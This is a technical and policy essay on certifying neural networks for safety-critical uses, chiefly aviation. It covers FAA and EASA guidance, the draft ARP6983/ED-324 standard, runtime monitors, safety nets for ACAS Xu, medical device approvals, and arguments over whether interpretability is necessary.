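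An applicant agrees the details with the FAA through an Issue Paper, which records how one project will handle a new certification question. Collins Aerospace used this process for its network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function. The FAA did not relax the requirements for the network because it was only one part of a larger software system.

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA listed six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements for their own system, such as a network that estimates an aircraft's height above the runway from a camera image, and to show that the installed version meets them.

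The first characteristic, precision, is how closely the network's outputs match the answers in the developer's data. If the recorded height is 50 metres and the network gives 51, the error is one metre. Expected error is a statistical estimate of the error on new images during use. The level of confidence is a measure of how good that estimate is. For instance, the developer might have 95 per cent confidence that the error stays below two metres on 99 per cent of landings.

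Sensitivity is the change in output when an input changes slightly. In the small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, raising the first input from 2 to 2.1 while the second stays at 1 raises the first label's score from 6 to 6.4, so the score changes four times as much as the input. If the inputs are −1 and 0, the same small increase in the first input has no effect. A single typical value would therefore be misleading, so a developer has to measure sensitivity across the whole range of inputs.

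Data completeness means that the developer's data cover the whole range of valid inputs. The remaining characteristic is the model's behaviour, which the FAA divides into intended behaviour, within the operational design domain, and unintended behaviour, outside it. This is narrower than the usual meaning of unintended behaviour in certification, which includes any behaviour not specified in the requirements. If the runway camera ignored trucks without beacons in good daylight, the FAA's definition would class that as intended behaviour. The developer would then have to catch the missed trucks as errors, which is possible only if the test data include such trucks.

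A developer can measure all six characteristics from inputs, outputs and data without interpreting the network's activations. The roadmap's principles seem more demanding. In the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. As worded there, oversight is enough without understanding, and a pilot can oversee a system by checking its advice against other instruments without knowing how it works. Traceability remains a problem unless the FAA accepts data and measured performance as a sufficient link between decisions and requirements.

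### The joint standard

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one method that both authorities accept. For conventional software, that method is DO-178C. In 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, began work on a counterpart for machine learning. The draft is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

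The draft uses EASA's ideas of learning assurance and the W-shaped process. Its basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, which combines one or more models with the data processing they need. The constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware or form part of a single piece, but developers treat it as one unit for assurance. The usual system safety assessment still applies above the constituent, and DO-178C and the equivalent hardware standard still apply below it. The committee that wrote the draft also considered work from outside aviation, including UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems.

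The first edition of the standard will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples, at assurance level C or below. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment requires level A or B, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. It will also exclude information security and human factors, such as how to explain a network's output to a pilot. Separate reports will cover these two subjects.

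In their 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE described an installed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equated safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. These statements are consistent only if the threshold defines what is correct. For example, a model that misses one vehicle in a thousand would be correct if its requirement allowed that many misses. If conventional software missed one vehicle in a thousand, engineers would look for the faulty line and fix it.

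EASA and the FAA both have reservations about the draft standard. EASA worries mainly about timing, because it wants the standard to support its rules under the AI Act. It also insists that the standard apply to air traffic systems as well as aircraft, cover each model from beginning to end, and draw on experience from a wide range of projects. The FAA objects more fundamentally that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

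The FAA has good reason for its concern, since a careful process can still produce a bad network, as Cheng and colleagues found with their motorway networks. But tests of the finished model cannot demonstrate the failure rates that the most critical functions require, so an authority that cannot interpret a network needs evidence from both the development process and tests.

The amount of testing needed could explain the restriction to level C, though neither authority gives this as its reason. Level C applies to major failures, which would require about 300,000 hours of failure-free testing. A hundred computers replaying realistic flights day and night could complete this in about four months, but they would need 34 years for hazardous failures, which fall under level B. Tests of behaviour can therefore still provide much of the evidence at level C, provided that the replayed flights represent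 real ones.

NPA 2025-07 may allow some components that are slightly too critical for the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE pair level C with AL3 on a scale where lower numbers are stricter, while 120magl reports that the NPA starts at AL2. If both documents use the same scale, applicants would have to agree methods individually for the components that only the NPA covers.

Nobody can use the standard yet. The first SAE ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. Until the authorities accept a common method, a manufacturer may have to prepare one set of evidence for EASA and another for the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all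 work for manufacturers, warn that the extra cost could prevent companies from using machine learning at all. They suggest running joint pilot projects and having the two authorities accept each other's findings.

### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to many industries. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 13 covers transparency and the information given to the people who use a system.

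These requirements reach aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that EASA brings them into its own rules. NPA 2025-07 is the agency's first response. According to 120magl, the proposed counterpart to Article 13 is a requirement for operational explainability in an article on human-centred design. An aircraft maker would show EASA that it complies through the same process as for its other safety evidence. The explainability requirement mainly concerns what a pilot or controller needs to know, so a manufacturer could meet it without answering many of an assessor's questions about the network.

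The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Another Omnibus Package* (2026), the changes delay some obligations, reduce burdens on smaller companies and try to prevent double regulation where product safety laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, already apply. Its later article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act already applied to aviation through a sector law, and EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference still presents Article 108 as the link between the two. The delay gives EASA more time to finish its specifications and the committee more time to finish the standard.

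### Limits in other industries

The draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, would exclude a network that lacks adequate assurance methods, even if its failure could do little damage. EASA first considers how much damage a failure could do, so it could accept a poorly understood network in a minor role but would at first reject a well-understood one at level A.

The rail standard, EN 50716, lets developers argue for an exception to its "not recommended" rating but does not list acceptable evidence, so an applicant with a good case has less guidance than one in aviation.

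The table compares the main documents. A limit of C leaves out the two strictest levels, A and B.

| Rule | Legal force | Highest level allowed | What must be explained, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects | C at first | Technical behaviour to engineers and assessors; outputs to users |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, not yet adopted | Excludes potentially catastrophic failures | Outputs and limitations to users; data, training and risks to authorities |
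| FAA roadmap and Issue Papers | Policy, with evidence agreed for each project | No general limit, but first uses at low levels such as D | Measured characteristics of the model to the FAA |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | C | Data, training and performance to assessors; explanations for users are outside its scope |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, applied to aviation through EASA's rules | No assurance level | Information about the system to users |
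| EN 50716 (rail) | Industry standard | "Not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4 | Reasons for using AI to the assessor |

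## Which neural networks have been approved, and on what evidence?

Civil aviation authorities have a short record of approving neural networks. An authority's agreement on what evidence it would accept is not an approval, although companies sometimes call a network certifiable on that basis. Medical regulators have authorised many products that contain neural networks, and they usually ask for much less evidence than aviation authorities do.

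### Collins Aerospace and cruising altitudes

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilots, who decide whether to use it. To begin the process with the FAA, the company submitted a white paper describing the network, its operational design domain, its training procedure, and how engineers had collected and prepared the data. It also gave test results for accuracy and reliability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance at level D and documented it in an approved Issue Paper.

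The Issue Paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment, but does not itself approve a product. To sell equipment under such an order, a manufacturer must show that it meets the standard and obtain an authorisation. Installing it in an aircraft requires a further approval. The agreement supports only the conclusion that the FAA and one company could settle what evidence a simple, frozen network needs when its failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, go further and regard the project as a demonstration that the FAA can certify machine learning under existing processes.

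Collins deliberately chose an easy case. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

Level D of DO-178C also omits some of the requirements that neural networks are least able to meet. Developers do not have to show structural coverage or trace source code to requirements. An agreement at level C would have to address both.

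### The expected European approvals

Several manufacturers have applied to EASA for approval of learned components, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether EASA has granted any.

The Swiss company Daedalean, EASA's partner in developing learning assurance, was an early applicant. According to a roadmap on its website, it applied in December 2021 for approval of a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. By April 2022, the FAA had issued an Issue Paper and EASA a Certification Review Item. The company planned to certify this system and a landing guidance system at level C in 2023, and to upgrade the guidance system to level B in 2024 so that it could land an aircraft in an emergency. EASA's initial limit of level C would have ruled out the upgrade. Daedalean missed the 2023 date, and in 2025 the defence manufacturer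 Destinus agreed to buy the company. It is unclear whether any authority has approved either system since.

The landing system took part in a joint research project with the FAA. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reports that FAA staff were on board for test flights in Florida in March 2021, which included 18 approaches to runways, some of which were not in the training data. The system detected runways from up to five kilometres away, and the project concluded that learning assurance was compatible with the FAA's rules. But by the 3/n rule, even 18 approaches without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of about one in six.

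Cima and colleagues assessed what could happen if Daedalean's traffic detection failed. The table compares a version that advises a pilot with one that an autonomous aircraft relies on.

| Failure of traffic detection | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Stops with a warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
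| Stops without a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Stops without a warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The same failure is usually less severe with a pilot on board, because the pilot is also looking out for traffic. The ratings depend on pilots staying as alert as they would be without the system. Uber's operator in Tempe did not stay alert, so a manufacturer would need evidence that pilots do.

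A hazardous failure normally requires level B, which is stricter than the level in Daedalean's original plan. Developers can sometimes assign a lower level to one part of a system if an independent part protects against the same failure. Daedalean has kept confidential how it assigned levels to the parts of its system.

### Research demonstrations

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and Florian Holzapfel argued that a low-criticality system using a frozen convolutional network, a type often used for images, could meet all the objectives in the existing aviation standards if its developers followed certain rules. They judged that their example, a classifier that reads airport signs in camera images, complied with level D. In 2023 they proposed a level C version with two networks of different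 designs.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites the sign classifier as evidence that conventional assurance can work for some networks up to level C, and concludes that higher levels need new methods. The compliance claims are the researchers' own assessment, and no authority has to accept them.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a GE Aerospace study for the FAA, develops a safety argument for a level A learned system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. The argument uses the Overarching Properties, a few general claims that a developer could support instead of meeting every objective in DO-178C. One is that any part of the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety. This is probably the hardest claim to support for a trained network,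 because no one can separate the weights that the requirements call for from the rest. The FAA sponsored the study as research and has not committed itself to approving such a system.

### Confining the learned part

Most of these designs give the network a narrow task and surround it with conventional software. Jean-Guillaume Durand of air taxi developer Joby Aviation told the panel covered by Evans that only three functions in the company's autonomous flight system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Cima and colleagues also recommend keeping the learned part small. Daedalean's network processes one image at a time, and conventional software combines the results into a track for each aircraft.

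A runtime monitor adds further protection. The standards organisation ASTM sets out an arrangement for drones in which a monitor watches a complex component, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function if the monitor detects danger. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system that works this way. A network finds the runway's centre line in camera images so the aircraft can follow it. The monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision program finds the line in a clearly different place. It can also react to images unlike the training data, but the designers did not rely on this check for safety.

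An assessor can evaluate the position check without understanding the network, because the safety margin it needs doesn't depend on why the network steered wrongly. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres a second and drifts sideways by one metre for every ten metres it moves forward. If the monitor takes a second to react and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second squared, it will travel another 35 metres before stopping and drift 3.5 metres. If the position measurement can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor must act while the aircraft still appears to be at least 5.5 metres from the edge.

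### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network's test results apply only to inputs like those its developers tested. Luuk van Dijk, a founder of Daedalean, said that a developer must prove that the system will flag inputs it cannot recognize (Head, 2019, *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot*).

The simplest checks compare the aircraft's altitude, its location and the time of day with the conditions covered by the training data. Others measure properties of the image, such as its average brightness and its contrast (how much the brightness varies). Cima and colleagues recommend also measuring small regions of the image, because an aircraft may be hard to see against one dark patch even if the rest is clear. Software can brighten an image until it passes the brightness check, but this does not restore details that the camera did not record.

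Another method trains an autoencoder on ordinary images to compress each one into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the original. This is a different kind of autoencoder from those that researchers use to search for features. It usually reconstructs images well if they resemble its training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unfamiliar. But this detector is itself a neural network, so an assessor would need evidence that it works.

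All these methods reduce an image to a summary, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, too many to compare directly with the range of images the network was trained for. An abnormal summary indicates an unusual image, but some unusual images have normal summaries. For example, a fire engine on the runway at noon may not change the image's overall brightness or contrast.

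False alarms are another problem. Suppose one image in a million is unfamiliar, and a detector finds 99 per cent of these but also flags one ordinary image in a thousand. Over a million images, or about 28 hours of camera operation, the detector would raise about a thousand false alarms and, on average, one correct alarm.

An aircraft that stopped at every alarm would be useless, but pilots would learn to ignore alarms that only lit a lamp. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. This filters out brief errors but slows the response to a real danger, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe.

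### Redundant channels on a freight train

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues argue that driverless freight trains with learned obstacle detection are already certifiable. They describe their analysis as a thought experiment. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on tracks closed to the public. Prototypes exist for open railways, which people and vehicles can enter, but at the time of the study none was fully certified to run without staff.

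In the proposed design, conventional software controls the train and can be assessed under existing rail standards. Learned components are used only in perception, to help detect obstacles. For this part, the researchers use UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, and ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard. Three detection units, each with two channels, examine the track, and a voter compares their results. The system takes the safe course unless all three units agree.

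Peleska and colleagues calculate that this design would produce a hazard less than once in 10 million hours, even with cameras as the only sensors. They consider this rate acceptable for SIL 3. The result applies to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because they know of no reliable published failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. They do not think anyone can yet show that high-speed driverless passenger trains are safe.

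The calculation depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose each unit misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion times. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects all three units, such as thick fog, they all miss about one obstacle in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding radar, lidar or infrared sensors, which would reduce the risk because fog and darkness affect them differently. Requiring agreement also makes false alarms more common, since any one unit can stop the train.

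The study also proposes a way to estimate each network's error rate. Engineers would analyse the network's layers and divide all possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. They would then run statistical tests that cover these classes, rather than testing random images alone. This method uses the network's internal structure but doesn't require anyone to say what its neurons represent.

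### A table of corrections for ACAS Xu

The drone collision avoidance system ACAS Xu allows a much stronger check, because its designers already have a table with the correct advice. In 2021, a team that included engineers from Airbus proposed a hybrid of a neural network and a small table, called a safety net. Christensen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Engineers divide the range of inputs into boxes whose boundaries are values in the original table.
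2. For each box, verification software checks whether all the advice the network could give there agrees with the table.
3. If the software cannot confirm this, engineers copy the table's entries for that box into the safety net.
4. In flight, a conventional program first looks for the current situation in the safety net. If it finds an entry, it uses that advice, and otherwise it asks the network.

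The 2021 study covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The two best networks matched the table about 95 per cent of the time. Their safety nets took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, while the networks took up more than 100 megabytes each.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, openly available systems, one that gives turning advice and one that tells the pilot to climb or descend. They compared the networks with every entry in the tables, about 2.2 million for turning and 36 million for climbing and descending. The turning networks gave the correct advice in 99.65 per cent of cases, so their safety net stored about 7,500 corrections. The climbing and descending networks were correct in 97.77 per cent and needed over 800,000 corrections. The climbing and descending system still takes up only about 223 megabytes, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for a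 version based entirely on tables. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally invalidate the results, but here the data include every input the networks will receive, because the software rounds each real situation to the nearest table entry. The guarantee does not cover the effects of this rounding. The original system instead estimates values between neighbouring entries, and the 2021 method checks each whole box. Neither method can correct a mistake in the original table.

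Christensen and colleagues point out that even their worst network could satisfy EASA's verification objectives, because the safety net would correct all its errors. The assurance therefore comes from the table, and the network only saves memory. A full version of ACAS Xu would have over 20,000 times as many entries in each part as the simplified turning system, so the memory figures would be much larger. Nobody can build such a safety net for a camera system, because there is no table of correct answers for all possible images.

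### What a monitor must know

A monitor for a camera system needs its own information about the surroundings. On a taxiway, GPS can show that an aircraft has left the centre line. But if a network fails to detect another aircraft in the sky, a monitor can catch the mistake only by finding that aircraft itself. Radio signals could help if the other aircraft transmits its position, but not all aircraft do.

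Cima and colleagues argue that such a monitor may have to be as complex as the network it checks, and at least as difficult to certify. If so, it might be better to add that complexity to the main system. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, and a system that fails often is of little use. Cima and colleagues conclude that a monitor and a fallback cannot generally replace safety evidence about the main system. They want the network, the tracking software and the detector for unfamiliar inputs to be developed together to a high assurance level.

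The fallback must also be safe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but stopping on an active runway may put it in the path of another aircraft. In San Francisco, the Cruise car's fallback was to pull over, and it dragged the woman along the road as it did so.

According to Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, the ISO and IEC report that defines the three classes of AI technology assumes that ordinary software consults a learned model for information, which does not fit a network that itself sends commands to the controls. NASA tested such a network in an F-15 fighter in the early 2000s, partly to help pilots keep control after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces.

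Ladkin argues that any safety function would have to go between such a controller and the parts it moves. But a conventional controller designed for an undamaged aircraft may not be able to fly a damaged one, so the safety function might have no safe controller to switch to. The NASA flights were experiments over a sparsely populated desert with a pilot on board.

### Medical devices

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had passed 1,200 entries by July 2025, though not all of these devices use neural networks. About three-quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, where they may mark suspicious areas on a scan or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. A doctor normally still reads the scan.

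Most of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. As evidence, manufacturers of image-reading devices usually compare the device's results with those of experts on stored images. The FDA does not require manufacturers to trace a network's weights to requirements. It can authorise a plan for changes in advance, so that a manufacturer can retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application.

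Some devices have undergone more demanding tests. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a specialist interpreting the images. The manufacturer set accuracy targets in advance, then tested the device on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected the disease in 87 per cent of the patients who had it and gave the correct result for 91 per cent of those who did not.

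IDx-DR therefore missed about one affected patient in eight. A trial with a few hundred patients can measure such a rate, but no feasible test can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion flight hours. The FDA could accept IDx-DR's errors because the device reaches people who might otherwise not be screened at all, and a later examination may find a case that it missed. If a network in an aircraft fails, there may be no later opportunity to correct the error.

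Researchers have criticised the evidence for medical devices. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined public summaries for 130 authorised devices and found that 126 had been tested only on data that had already been collected. The summaries for 93 devices did not report testing at more than one site. When the researchers trained their own networks to detect collapsed lungs, the networks were less accurate at hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

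Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 43 per cent of 521 authorised devices had no published clinical validation data. The manufacturers may have given the FDA confidential results, but a hospital cannot use unpublished results to judge whether a device will work for its own patients.

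## Is transparency necessary for certification, or only one route to it?

The FDA has authorised many medical devices that contain neural networks without requiring an explanation of what the weights mean, so that kind of transparency is not necessary for every approval. The dispute is about functions whose failure could kill many people, where no feasible test can show that failures are rare enough.

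### The argument in premises

The case for necessity has three premises:

1. Certification needs justified confidence that a product has no unacceptable unintended behaviour.
2. At the strictest assurance levels, testing alone cannot provide this confidence.
3. Only an examination of a design whose states have known meanings can provide the rest.

If all three are true, no authority can certify a trained network at those levels, because nobody knows what its internal states mean.

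Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) come close to this argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They hold that classical assurance requires "near-complete understanding" of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. But they do not conclude that neural networks should be excluded from critical systems.

Few people would dispute the first premise as worded. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US military systems, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks. The words "sufficient" and "unacceptable" allow for known errors, such as the eye-screening device IDx-DR's failure to detect disease in some affected patients. Without those two words, no component with a measurable error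 rate could pass.

The second premise follows from the 3/n rule for failure-free testing. *White paper* (2026), which concerns the transfer of civilian research to defence, adds that field conditions can differ from the tests and that opponents may try to make a system fail. However, the argument does not exclude networks at levels C and D, because enough testing is feasible there.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis as sources of evidence for a safety claim. Formal analysis does not always need a readable design. The safety net for drone collision avoidance corrects every wrong answer a network gives, and its designers did not need to find out what any neuron meant. The premise is therefore false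 for components whose output engineers can check against a correct answer for every input, but it remains plausible for a network that processes camera images.

### What a readable design contributes

A statistical argument explains why engineers value a readable design so highly. Zhao and colleagues adopt Bev Littlewood and John Rushby's idea that the work DO-178C requires is best understood as evidence of "possible perfection", the possibility that a program contains no dangerous error. A perfect program would never fail, however long it ran, whereas a program with even a very low failure rate will eventually fail if it runs for long enough.

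Suppose engineers have reviewed a program and are 90 per cent confident that it is perfect. If it is not, they assume nothing about its failure rate, λ. The program then runs for n hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another n hours without failing is

(0.9 + 0.1e^(−2λn)) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λn)).

This probability is at least about 97 per cent for any value of λ. For a further period ten times as long as the test, the minimum is about 93 per cent, and it never drops below 90 per cent for any period. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, which began with no such confidence, gave only an even chance of no failure in the next n hours.

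The landing-gear software could be perfect in this sense, because a table defines the correct response to each of the four sensor readings. A network that detects vehicles in camera images could not be perfect, because some images are ambiguous. Making the network readable would not remove this limit, which would also apply to a hand-written program for the same task.

Transparency could still help engineers find avoidable errors, such as a reliance on flashing beacons. But transparency alone could not justify the same long-term confidence in a perception system as it does in the landing-gear software. Engineers would have to argue that the whole aircraft stays safe when the network is wrong.

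### Choosing models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues for interpretable models. She thinks developers usually lose nothing by choosing them, and calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She also argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users do not know which.

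Her evidence comes mostly from data whose inputs have clear meanings. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Because her team could read the models, they found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they ended up with were simple.

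Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. A three-rule model based only on age and past crimes is about as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks got each entry wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the forms would contain at least one mistake.

Rudin has proposed a rule under which nobody could use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives without first proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), people would probably use opaque models for these decisions rarely, if ever, under such a rule. In aviation, the rule would count against Collins Aerospace's network for recommending cruising altitudes, because a conventional algorithm for the task exists and the rule does not consider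 the computing power that the network saves.

The rule would have less effect on a runway camera. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She still believes developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. One such design compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and shows the closest matches as the reasons for its output. An assessor could see that the network had matched a truck's cab to another cab. But ordinary network layers would still calculate how similar the two were, and the assessor could not interpret those layers.

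### A conventional last step

Landgrebe (2022) argues in *Certifiable AI* that deep networks cannot be explained. He defines an explanation as a causal account of how a model produces its output, which nobody can give for millions of interacting terms. In his view, heatmaps and labelled neurons offer only "interpretation", which gives people a subjective sense of meaning but is useless for technical systems. He asks who would be satisfied with a pacemaker whose operation had merely been interpreted.

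He proposes a chain of learned and conventional components, with conventional ones at the critical steps, and does not rule out certifying networks. His main example is a program that handles customers' messages for an electricity company. Its early steps, some of them learned, translate a sentence into logical formulas. A theorem prover, a program that draws exact logical conclusions, then checks whether the formulas amount to a known request, such as cancelling a contract. If they do, a set of rules carries out the request; otherwise, the program passes the message to a member of staff.

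Landgrebe claims that the result is deterministic, testable and reliable even if some earlier steps are learned. The last steps are easier to certify mainly because people wrote them to carry out stated rules, not because they are deterministic. A frozen network is normally deterministic too.

The claim of reliability also depends, as Landgrebe himself states, on the translation into formulas being correct. If the learned part turned a question about cancelling into a request to cancel, the theorem prover's deduction would be valid, but the company would still lose a customer. Similarly, a rule that warns pilots of any vehicle on the runway is easy to verify but gives no warning if the network has missed the vehicle. A conventional last step can block outputs that break a known rule but cannot recover information lost in an earlier step.

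### Trusting the system around the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue more generally for putting trust in the system instead of the network. They distinguish "safe AI", which tries to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", and argue that developers should treat learned parts as untrusted black boxes that other components check during use. They also argue that the required level of assurance should depend on the harm the particular application could do, not on general properties of the model.

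This approach still requires engineers to know how the system as a whole works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. On a taxiway, they can know this without interpreting the network, because a conventional monitor compares the aircraft's GPS position with the edge of the pavement.

The approach becomes difficult when the monitor also has to recognise objects. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a monitor may itself need machine learning, and recommend that it differ from the main system. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they also maintain that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the surroundings built by a learned perception system. An authority would then have two components that nobody fully understands. Bloomfield and Rushby want proof that learned monitors are more reliable than the systems they check, but at the strictest levels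 no feasible test could provide it.

For the hardest perception tasks, then, their proposal reduces the risk but leaves a gap between what engineers can test and what they need to know. Other sensors can narrow that gap. For example, a radar unit that detects any solid object ahead doesn't have to identify it as a pedestrian, although it might also stop the car for a metal sign.

### Reliability without an explanation

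The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people should not always demand explanations from medical AI, because doctors often use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. In both cases, they relied on evidence that the drug worked.

London also points out that treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Since using a less accurate model can also lead to deaths, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

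Robert Sparrow, Joshua Hatherley and a colleague replied that the preference for accurate but opaque models may be the lethal prejudice. A model should be judged by how patients fare after a doctor has used it, and a doctor may make better use of a slightly less accurate model if they can understand it. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors do, and studies of displays for operators suggest that the answer will vary with the task.

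A well-known example from Rich Caruana and colleagues supports both sides. They compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have sent the wrong people home. More testing on the same records would not have revealed the problem, because they contained the same pattern. Someone had to notice the odd rule or test the model in its intended role.

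London's argument is strongest where a trial can measure the errors that matter. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Aircraft certification involves both situations, because engineers understand the mechanics of landing gear but nobody has a comparable theory of how to recognise every vehicle in an image. Experience can justify using the camera system in a minor role, but not at the strictest levels.

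Maya Krishnan, whose 2020 paper Pedeferri (2021) summarised in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. She also argues that people usually want it for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that by treating one possible means as the goal, they may overlook better ones. Rudin thinks the meaning of interpretability depends on the field and Landgrebe says this is wrong, a disagreement that supports Krishnan's first point. For certification, her advice would be to ask what each person needs to know or do, and then to look for any method that meets that need.

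### The comparison with pilots

Authorities license pilots on the basis of examinations and experience, although nobody can inspect how a pilot's brain reaches a decision. Perhaps a network can earn trust in the same way. London makes the same comparison with doctors, whose judgement depends on associations that they often cannot explain.

Certifying a network resembles licensing a pilot in some ways. A pilot passes written, medical and practical examinations, then flies under supervision, and airlines keep testing pilots throughout their careers. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar progression for networks, in which a system enters service under restrictions that its operator relaxes as evidence accumulates. Because pilots make mistakes, authorities also require a second pilot on most airliners, along with checklists and warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby would similarly add other protections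 around a network.

However, examinations and supervised hours only partly explain why people trust pilots. American airline pilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 hours without an accident would show only that a pilot has fewer than one accident every 500 hours, a terrible record for an airline. Examiners can accept so little evidence about one person because they know a lot about people in general. For example, a candidate who can land in a crosswind and follow a controller's instructions can almost certainly recognise a fire engine, so examiners don't test for that.

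That assumption can't safely be made about a neural network. Landgrebe cites research in which adding the same small disturbance to different images made classifiers label a sock as an elephant and a whale as a bird. Another classifier had learned to recognise horses from writing printed on the photographs, and it labelled cars as horses when researchers added that writing to pictures of cars. An examiner who designs a test around human weaknesses would probably not look for such errors.

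Copies of a network also share their errors. Suppose an unusual fire engine appears on runways 1,000 times a year. If each pilot has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking it, about ten will. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that training has left a network unable to recognise it. Probably no copy will miss it, but if one does, they all will, 1,000 times a year. The average is ten misses a year in both cases, but the network's failures all come together. For the same reason, a second copy of the network would be useless as a second pilot. But a developer can correct every copy with a single update, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one.

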